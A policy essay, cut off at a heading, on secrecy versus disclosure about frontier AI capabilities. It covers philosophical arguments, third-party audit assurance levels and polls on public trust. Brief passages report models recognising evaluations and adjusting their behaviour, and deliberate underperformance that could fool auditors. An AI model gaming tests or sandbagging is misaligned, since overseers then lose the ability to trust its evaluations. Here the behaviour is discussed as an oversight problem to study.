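The first three arguments concern what attackers or rivals could do with information. The public-alarm argument is a prediction about how ordinary people will react to it, and it requires keeping something different secret. Few people would panic over a mathematical method they cannot follow. They are frightened by the news that a capability exists, so preventing alarm requires hiding its existence, which is what voters most need to know.

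One reasonable argument for secrecy is that it can protect people from the effects of other people's panic, as well as from their own fear. If enough depositors hear that AI can break bank security and rush to empty their accounts, the bank may fail, and the customers who stayed calm may lose money too.

Both sides can find support in the events of December 2026. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity firms soared. By the Saturday, a US official was assuring people that they did not need to hoard food. Anthropic had added to the confusion that Monday by publishing separate research on post-quantum cryptography. Outside cryptographers judged that it posed no practical threat, but many people confused it with the undisclosed findings.

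Soghoian blames the panic on a lack of information. As he understands it, the experts who knew the details had promised to keep quiet, and the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards published only a short statement that named no affected systems. The public had only social media posts from people who may or may not have been informed. He fears that organisations will now rush their upgrades, which would cost more and cause more breakdowns than a planned change.

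That week cannot settle the dispute. The public got a partial disclosure, so nobody saw how people would have reacted to full candour or to silence. Market prices are also a poor measure of panic, since Bitcoin relies on cryptography and selling it after an official warning about cryptography may be sensible. Survey experiments are better suited to the question because they can compare people who receive such news with people who do not.

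Critics call the argument paternalistic because it lets a company or an agency decide what other adults can cope with, and they would object even if the prediction were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Sidgwick wanted to keep some complicated moral rules from the general public, and lists bad consequences that could justify this: people may lack the time to apply the rules, misunderstand them, or come to distrust the whole theory. Someone who hides a capability to avoid panic makes similar assumptions about the public, and often has something to gain from making them.

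The danger of a bank run can justify wording a warning carefully and delaying it briefly so that it arrives with instructions. Neither requires keeping a capability secret for months.

### Second-order publicity

Even when there is a good reason for secrecy, the problem of who decides remains. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) remarks that people tend to treat political secrecy as corruption and to tolerate it only as a compromise, if at all. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had proposed terms for such a compromise two decades earlier.

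Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, yet some policies that citizens would support only work if the details are secret. His solution to this dilemma is second-order publicity. Officials may keep a policy or a fact secret, but the decision to allow that kind of secret must itself be public, and citizens and their representatives must be able to challenge it.

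Thompson's standard is stricter than Kant's, because Thompson wants the principle to be announced, whereas Kant only imagines announcing it. Sidgwick took the opposite view, that the idea that secrecy can make an action right should itself be kept fairly secret. This doctrine would certainly fail Thompson's test, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it might pass Kant's if stated broadly enough, for instance as the principle that any means are acceptable if they serve the utilitarian ideal.

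The secrecy around the cryptographic methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding nearly meets the standard for justified secrecy. People know that the secret exists, who holds it, roughly what it concerns and why the companies will not publish it. Within days, critics were publicly debating whether the government had handled the matter well. The arrangement still lacks a published rule on who may decide to withhold such findings and when the secrecy must end. Soghoian, considering the possibility that the NSA had known of the weaknesses for years, argues that decisions to keep a vulnerability secret should involve people outside the intelligence agencies. The same reasoning applies to weaknesses that a company finds.

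The NSA's review of unreleased models fails, if VandeHei's account is accurate. He reports that the agency scrutinises these models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the review to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not establish why officials hide it. He thinks the government's handling of the encryption problem was smart, and its decisions about individual models may also have been good. A policy of checking dangerous models before release might easily pass Kant's test, because most people would probably accept it. But people who don't know about the review can't challenge its standards or ask a court whether the agency has the authority to conduct it. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canada's parliament described this as a "layering of secrecy", in which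 both the decisions and the orders behind them are hidden.

Second-order publicity can even cover cases where admitting that a secret exists would give it away. Under freedom of information law, a US agency may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it has a document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this defensible as long as the public can debate the permitted grounds and there are procedural checks on their use. A similar rule for AI could let a developer stay silent about a capability while an outside body, named in law, checked that the silence was justified. The rule would have to be fairly specific, because one that said only that developers may withhold dangerous information would give citizens almost nothing to challenge, even though the rule itself was public.

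## The case that disclosure alone does not earn trust

Even if an AI company published everything about its strongest model, most readers could not judge it, because they could not rerun the tests and many could not follow the results. Some critics therefore think the public's main problem is that it cannot tell honest developers from dishonest ones, however much they publish. These critics want well-placed trust rather than more trust, meaning that people rely on those who are trustworthy and refuse to rely on those who are not. On this view, disclosure would do harm if it led people to trust a careless company.

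### O'Neill on secrecy and deception

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from the lectures, O'Neill (2002) says that deception is the real enemy of trust and that secrecy may not be an enemy at all. People trust relatives who have never shown them a bank statement, and patients confide in doctors expecting them to tell nobody else. Transparency ends secrecy, but anyone who wants to mislead the public can still do so in published statements.

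O'Neill thinks transparency can even increase deception. People who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth", and head teachers may write bland, uninformative references. Large amounts of information also make falsehoods harder to spot, especially when readers cannot find out who first made a claim. She concludes that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on it.

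In her 2009 lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that non-experts need evidence they can use to judge someone's honesty, reliability, competence and motives. Medical consent forms often fail to provide it. Patients sign them without understanding them. Their signatures protect doctors from liability, but patients might trust their doctors more after a short, honest explanation. A long technical report on an AI model could fail its readers in the same way.

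O'Neill's historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She observes that reported trust fell over the decades when institutions became more open and accountable, and suspects that openness was the wrong remedy. But institutions may have opened up because people already distrusted them. She also doubts that polls about trust measure much, since people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still get annoyed when their operations are delayed.

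Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that transparency does more harm than O'Neill thought. O'Neill worried that experts would invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen adds that they may change what they do, choosing only actions that outsiders can easily understand. For example, the watchdog Charity Navigator long rated charities largely by how little they spent on overheads, and some charities cut so many staff that they became less effective. An AI developer under similar pressure might favour tests that produce a simple score over slower investigations that would reveal more. Nguyen still thinks the public needs transparency where the stakes are high and the people under scrutiny are likely to be biased. Frontier AI companies seem to meet both conditions.

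*Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) offers a more optimistic reply to Stephen John, who had argued that openness can cause unwarranted distrust when people have a false picture of how experts work. In 2009, for instance, someone published a cache of climate scientists' emails, and phrases such as "hide the decline" looked like evidence of fraud to people who did not know the context. Moore quotes O'Neill's related point that plants do not flourish if we keep pulling them up to check their roots.

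Moore accepts that this can happen, but points out that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on "trust proxies", such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper or a campaign group, that have studied the matter more closely. For example, AIDS activists in the group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. Moore also thinks distrust is useful, because it leads people to scrutinise experts and build safeguards that make experts behave better. According to Bruno's *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), Jeremy Bentham similarly held that citizens should distrust public authorities in general and trust only those that have proved worthy of it.

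O'Neill would probably accept much of this, since she wants institutions to answer to people with the time and experience to assess them. But Moore gives publication a larger role than she does, because a document that most people cannot understand may still be useful to their proxies.

### Capability claims as advertising

A company that announces what its model can do is also advertising a product. It can exaggerate without lying by choosing the tests or settings that favor the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. If a model solves a problem once in fifty attempts and the company publishes only the solution, the announcement may be entirely true but will still mislead most readers.

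A company can also understate a capability. It may do so to avoid regulation, or because its own policy requires expensive safeguards once a model passes a certain score. It may also do so by mistake, because its testers did not find the right way to elicit the ability.

Critics who accuse AI companies of hype object to alarming claims as well as boastful ones. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells investors that it is ahead of its competitors, and gives itself a reason not to let anyone check. It has a motive to make the claim whether or not it is true, so the claim alone is weak evidence, as some critics said of Claude Mythos Preview. Reasons for secrecy deserve similar suspicion. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a study of decision-making algorithms, warns that people who call secrecy necessary "may be acting strategically".

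However, a claim can be true even if the developer has a motive to exaggerate, and outsiders can check some claims without access to the model. Mathematicians could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whoever wrote it, and a software company can confirm that a flaw reported by an AI developer exists. Such claims come close to the checkable claims O'Neill had in mind. A successful check shows that the model, perhaps with human help, succeeded at least once, but not how often it fails or what else it can do. Reassuring claims are much harder to check, because no single output could prove that a model is unable to help someone build a weapon.

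### When disclosure stops working

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure remedies some kinds of opacity but not others. Rost compares six ways of overseeing technology, from the rules for courtroom software to the voluntary promises of frontier AI developers, and orders them by capability asymmetry, which is how far a system's abilities exceed those of the people overseeing it.

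Disclosure works best against proprietary opacity, where a company hides something that outsiders could understand. American courts use a statistical model called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It predicts about as well as untrained volunteers do, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if trade-secret protection did not stop them. Its overseers lack only the information, so a law forcing the company to hand it over would solve most of the problem.

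Rost thinks disclosure helps only partly in two other situations. US regulators have authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. They could understand any one of these devices but struggle to keep up with them all. In the European Union, standards bodies turn legal ideas such as fairness into technical specifications with little democratic input. Publishing their deliberations would help citizens object, but someone would still have to turn the law into technical specifications.

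The remaining three kinds are the most relevant to frontier AI:

- **Epistemic opacity** means that overseers have no reliable way to measure what they need to know. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but tests of an AI model can only show that it has a capability, never that it lacks one.
- **Adversarial opacity** arises when a system reacts to being tested. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80%, and says that they adjust their behaviour accordingly. An evaluator with the model's weights and training logs may still not know how it will behave in ordinary use.
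- **Self-referential opacity** arises when a developer writes its own safety standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. Publishing all of this would not supply an independent judge.

Rost also explains why people cannot trust a frontier model the way they trust human experts. A patient who knows no medicine can still rely on a doctor, partly because other doctors would notice and dispute bad advice. A model far ahead of its overseers has no such peers to check it, and much of its track record comes from tests it may have learned to game.

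The evidence linking capability to failing oversight is thin. Rost rated all six cases alone, and acknowledges that one of them, developers' voluntary promises, combines the most capable systems with the weakest rules, so either could explain why oversight fails there. Without that case, the trend mostly disappears. Self-referential opacity, in which a company assesses its own product, seems in particular to have little to do with capability. A company is a poor judge of its own product even when the product is simple, and an outside examiner would help with both simple and advanced products.

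Adversarial opacity is a more serious problem for disclosure because it affects the evidence itself. Disclosure still has some value. If a developer reports that its model often recognises tests, readers know to discount the model's good behaviour in them.

### Four levels of audit

If the public cannot check AI companies, independent experts could do it on the public's behalf. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote this idea (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of developers' safety and security claims, and of their systems and practices, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an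 audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | One system, usually for a few weeks, with its safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Standard tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
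| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Key systems over several months, including some of their internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff from several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules for a release | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high assurance | The internals of every model over several years; training data; internal messages about safety; continuous records of computing use | The company carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
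| AAL-4: very high assurance | All of this, plus tamper-evident hardware records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. At AAL-2, auditors gather most of the evidence themselves, so they can catch a company that publishes only its best results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

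Audits below AAL-3 cannot reliably establish whether a company has a stronger model that it has told nobody about, although an honest company might volunteer the information. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

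They also estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading developer. Companies are more likely to object to the access than to the cost, since an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, process or decision.

AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Auditors can count chips and track how a company uses them, even if, as Rost objects, nobody can count AI capabilities as inspectors count centrifuges. Auditors could therefore become very confident that a company had not secretly trained a large model, while remaining much less certain about everything its known models can do. Models that recognise tests could fool auditors as well as developers. AAL-2 auditors would use access to a model's internals to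 check whether it is deliberately underperforming, but this may not always work.

### Trusting the auditor

When an auditor checks a developer, the public has to decide whether to trust the auditor instead of the developer. O'Neill raised this problem in her Reith Lectures when she said that auditors scrutinise accounts and asked, "but are they trustworthy?" She thinks there is no complete answer, because every system of checks eventually depends on trusting someone.

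Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as warnings about financial auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI evaluators are in a similar position because they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, making people wait before they move between auditors and developers, and creating a body to audit the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

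Even AVERI, which campaigns for audits, has raised some of its $7.5 million from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right, but a sceptic could reasonably want to know who they are.

An auditor may be easier to judge than a developer. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can ask who paid for an audit, whether the auditor has ever published a conclusion the client disliked, and whether a second auditor agreed. This is the kind of active checking O'Neill recommends. Polling could show whether the public would trust a private auditor, a regulator or a university in this role.

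The public may also misunderstand what an audit means. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance between people who think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and auditors who promise much less. An AI company could truthfully advertise its model as independently audited after an AAL-1 audit, which is not designed to detect deception. Customers who relied on that claim would be misplacing their trust.

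An unpublished audit cannot help the public decide whom to trust. O'Neill says that accountability systems serve both to make institutions behave better and to give other people evidence about them. A confidential audit may improve behavior, because managers who expect an inspection have a reason to fix problems, but it gives outsiders no evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or a redacted version.

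The company may control the public summary of an audit, as Anthropic controlled the redactions to METR's assessment. If it can also commission several audits and publish only the favourable ones, the published audits are another form of advertising. The company and the auditor could prevent this by agreeing before the work starts that the auditor will publish the scope, the assurance level and the conclusion, even if the conclusion is unfavourable. Voters would also need the summary to describe the model's main capabilities, because they cannot learn what the risks are from a verdict that the company manages them well.

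## What polls show about transparency and trust in AI

In polls, most Americans say they want AI companies to disclose more, and most say they distrust those companies. The polls do not show that secrecy caused the distrust. There appears to be no published poll about unreleased models. Existing surveys mostly cover publicly available AI products or businesses in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how people view secrecy about frontier AI.

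### Demand for disclosure

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the highest support for disclosure. On 18 and 19 June, the polling firm asked 1,690 US adults about a rule that would make AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". Of these, 89% supported the rule, 55% strongly. Support was equally high for having an independent third party review the most powerful systems before deployment. Strong support for the disclosure rule was more common among adults aged 65 and over (63%) than among those under 30 (47%).

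Advocates such as Kokotajlo want companies to publish more than safety-test results. A company could release all its safety-test results without disclosing how good its model is at mathematics. Respondents may also have understood "most powerful AI systems" in different ways. The phrase could include unreleased models, but someone who only knows ChatGPT would probably think of ChatGPT.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers transparency about how businesses use AI rather than about what frontier models can do. In telephone interviews with 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March, 76% said that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 12% said that they were. Opinion had barely changed since April 2025. These businesses include banks that use AI to assess loans and shops that use it to write advertisements. A customer might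 want to know whether AI rejected her loan application without caring what Anthropic's strongest model can do.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people think AI developers are candid. The firm asked whether US AI companies "are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products". Because the question is still about products, a respondent could call a company upfront because its chatbot carries clear warnings, whatever the company says about the models it keeps for itself.

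The best polling evidence on company secrecy comes from a question about whistleblowers. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June about a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks or legal violations to the government. The question explained that the bill would override non-disclosure agreements that stop many employees from speaking out, and that opponents say employees might leak proprietary information. The bill was supported by 69% and opposed by 14%. Unlike Verasight's respondents, these voters had heard a reason for secrecy, and most rejected it. However, the bill covers reports to the government, and someone could support it without wanting the same information made public.

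The same voters wanted to keep AI technology away from other countries. When the institute asked about their main goal for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Most also supported making companies protect their systems against foreign governments. Voters can hold these views and still want disclosure, but the institute did not ask what they would prefer if publishing a capability helped China.

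### Trust in products, companies and leaders

Pollsters ask about trust in several things, and the results are easy to confuse. Some questions are about AI itself. In a mid-February Economist poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans said they had little or no trust in AI, and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. In Quinnipiac's poll, 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a fact has good reason to report low trust in either poll, even if the chatbot's developer has been completely open.

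In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The drop ended two years of gradual improvement, though trust remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell more steeply among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%.

Poll questions about AI developers are more relevant to frontier secrecy. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

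YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic had little reason to tilt the survey towards a result that is unflattering to AI companies. But a company that commissions a survey chooses the questions and which findings to emphasise, and Anthropic's headline findings included nothing about what it withholds.

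After a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a frontier model, Verasight asked adults, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Most (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

AI executives also poll badly, at least among young adults. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that asked about 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Most respondents (69%) chose "don't trust" for Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had the best score, with 35% trusting him, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir had the worst, with 81% distrusting him. Several of the nine, including Elon Musk, are well known for their politics or their other businesses,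 so their scores also reflect opinions unrelated to how they handle AI.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily poll question from November, has a similar problem. A single trustworthiness rating for the "leaders of major AI companies" combines honesty with competence and motives. A respondent might think the leaders tell the truth and still rate them untrustworthy because they are building something dangerous.

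### Acceptance and the pace of AI

Low trust has not stopped people from using AI. In Pew's February survey, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. Quinnipiac found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Many people evidently use AI but don't trust its answers without checking them.

Questions about the speed of AI development measure something closer to political acceptance, and here the polls broadly agree:

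- Pew found in February that 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Another 16% were unsure.
- An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.
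- Half of the 1,502 registered voters in another September poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, published by the news site Semafor. A new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, was behind the poll.

These figures probably differ more because of the polls' samples and answer choices than because opinion changed. Pew and AP-NORC polled people seven months apart and got almost the same result, although many of the year's most impressive AI achievements came in between.

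CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than end it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

In a survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, 72% of Americans supported slowing or pausing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. People are often poor at predicting their own reactions, and a slowdown could happen without the public learning anything new about the models. But if the answers are sincere, many people would trust AI more after someone took the time to check it, which is closer to O'Neill's view of trust than to the view that publishing more is enough.

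### What people think AI can do

Whether knowledge makes people more accepting of AI depends partly on what they already believe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a project that asked experts and the US public to forecast AI progress. On questions about capabilities, the two groups' forecasts matched in 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. If the experts are right, many people who accept or reject AI are underestimating how capable it will become.

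Anthropic's survey gives some support to the idea that awareness of capabilities increases acceptance. People said how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks and how much AI involvement they wanted in that task in their own jobs. They were more willing to have AI involved in tasks they thought it did well. But even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI highest, nearly half wanted no AI involvement. The pattern also concerns useful office skills, so it gives little reason to expect that people would welcome a model because it was very good at breaking into computers.

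In Quinnipiac's poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it, and also more likely to be very excited, than people who said they knew hardly anything. Half of the first group were very concerned, compared with 31% of the second, and 12% were very excited, compared with 3%. Most of the second group were not excited at all.

The trend over time gives less reason to hope that familiarity will make people more favorable to AI. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Learning about AI may have made some people more negative, or both figures may have risen because AI was in the news more. Self-ratings are also a weak measure of knowledge,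 since someone who uses a chatbot every day may know nothing about frontier research.

### Who should oversee AI

The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a 10-point scale of importance, 78% rated monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and almost half gave it a 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*).

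People were much less sure who should be in charge. RAND asked respondents who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who picked a substantive option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Those who cared most about monitoring were more likely to favour a multinational partnership and less likely to favour private firms.

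Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as meaning that respondents had no opinion or preferred not to answer. That is plausible, but the answer could equally have come from people who had considered every option and trusted none. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two groups. RAND also asked who should operate the systems, which is a different question from who should inspect them. A respondent might want a company to run its own models and a regulator to check them.

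Other surveys about decisions or safety rules also find little support for leaving them to companies. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), developers came fourth among the bodies that should decide on advanced AI, behind scientific organisations and national regulators. In Anthropic's survey, independent experts were far ahead of every other institution. None of these results shows how people would feel about an auditor that the developer pays, or one that lets the developer redact its findings. "Independent expert" is an attractive description, and a real organisation such as METR might get less support once respondents heard how it gets access.

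Support for government oversight is also considerable. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government had been working with companies to test advanced models before release, focusing on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Of those polled, 59% supported the testing and 23% opposed it. Given a choice, 65% preferred mandatory review and 22% voluntary review. Voters also wanted the government rather than companies to lead on safety standards, by 62% to 24%.

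Still, Americans don't have much faith in the government. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well. People can reasonably prefer government oversight to none even if they expect it to be mediocre. But if a company discloses a dangerous capability only to the government, as happened at first with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, many Americans will not find that very reassuring.

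### Outside the United States

In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025, included in Stanford HAI's report, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Results from the United States may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would react if a developer disclosed its secrets only to officials.

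Across the 30 countries, 79% agreed that products and services using AI "should have to disclose that use". Like Quinnipiac's question, this one is about telling customers that a product uses AI. A company could comply by adding a label, without publishing any test of its strongest model.

People in Southeast Asia are among the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it. This fits the idea that people's acceptance of AI depends on whether they trust those who oversee it. But people who think well of their government may be more optimistic about many things, and Southeast Asian countries may have gained more from technology in recent decades. The comparison therefore does not show that better regulation would make Americans like AI.

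British opinion is closer to American opinion. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that about three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. People know what betting shops do, so they can dislike an industry for reasons other than secrecy.

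### Questions without a cost

Most people will support a good thing if nobody mentions a drawback. Verasight's disclosure question named no cost, such as helping attackers or foreign rivals. The AI Policy Institute's questions suggest how much this might matter. It named no cost when it asked about an "off switch" for powerful AI and similar safeguards, and 82% to 86% agreed. Support was lower for policies that it presented together with their opponents' arguments:

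| What the AI Policy Institute asked about | Objection in the question | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | None | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation and official control over products | 65% | 19% | 15% |
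| Government testing before release | Government influence over companies and slower US development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence and an advantage for China | 55% | 26% | 19% |

These are different policies, so the gaps do not measure the effect of mentioning an objection. The off-switch item also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement. If an objection reduced Verasight's 89% by as much as the largest gap in the table, a much smaller majority would still support publishing test results. Support might fall further if the objection were that publication could help China, given how many voters put keeping AI from America's enemies first.

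Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% preferred a ban on new data centres in their community to data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38%. Opinion on disclosure could shift in the same way if a poll asked people to choose between publishing test results, giving them to a regulator and letting an independent auditor read them. Verasight asked about publication and independent review separately, so nearly everyone could support both.

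Many respondents probably have no settled view on disclosure. Verasight's published results for that question contain four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, which together account for everyone. Other questions in the same poll allowed people to say they were unsure. A third did not know whether the industry's proposals for regulation mainly served the companies or the public, and 35% were unsure who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety. Some of these people must be among the 89% who supported disclosure. Their support still has value, but a well-argued campaign against disclosure could probably change some of their minds.

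People may also support a policy without caring much about it. AI came last of 13 issues in the Semafor poll. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a survey that asked Americans to make trade-offs, found that most agreed AI's benefits should be shared but ranked equal access near the bottom of their priorities. Fathom lists corporate accountability, verifiable standards and child safety among people's top priorities. Publishing test results might contribute to accountability and standards, but people who want to hold companies accountable may be thinking of fines and lawsuits rather than reports.

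### Whether secrecy caused the distrust

Americans distrusted AI companies before the most prominent secrecy disputes of 2026. Anthropic's survey ended in December 2025 and Pew's in February 2026, before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April. In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. News about withheld models cannot have caused this earlier distrust, although some people may have suspected for years that technology companies were hiding things.

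In Pew's surveys, the overall share of people without confidence in companies did not change between 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Party politics is a more likely explanation than secrecy, since AI companies did not become more open with Republicans and more secretive towards Democrats.

Worry about jobs may also cause distrust. In Gallup's survey, young adults' trust in businesses fell sharply in the same year that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75%. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common fear in every state. If people distrust AI companies mainly because they expect to lose work, telling them about stronger models could increase their distrust.

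Distrust might also produce the desire for transparency that pollsters find, since a person who already distrusts a company has more reason to demand its test results. Secrecy could still cause distrust, but a poll showing both distrust and a demand for disclosure would look much the same whether or not it did.

### Unreleased models

The available polls mostly concern models that companies sell or are about to sell. The AI Policy Institute asked about testing models "before release", and Verasight asked about independent review of systems before deployment. A respondent could support both proposals without considering what should happen to a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

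The closest available evidence comes from interviews with AI researchers about what they expect companies to do, not what they want them to do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports their answers on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". The group is too small to represent AI researchers as a whole, let alone the public.

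A useful poll would first tell respondents that some companies have models more capable than the ones they sell, since many people probably do not know this. It would then ask separately whether companies should have to reveal that such a model exists, what it can do and how they built it, because the reasons for secrecy differ. Half of the respondents could also read that disclosure might help criminals or foreign governments. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the support for disclosure remains after people hear the main argument against it.

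## Experiments on secrecy, information and trust

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an AI company hides what its strongest model can do. In related experiments, people trusted governments and companies less when they read that nobody could or would explain how an AI system worked. But giving people real information about an institution often failed to raise their trust in it, and sometimes lowered that trust.

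Most of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different things and then compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from what they read. Polls don't use random assignment, so they could not show whether secrecy caused Americans' distrust of AI companies.

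### Two reactions to one secret

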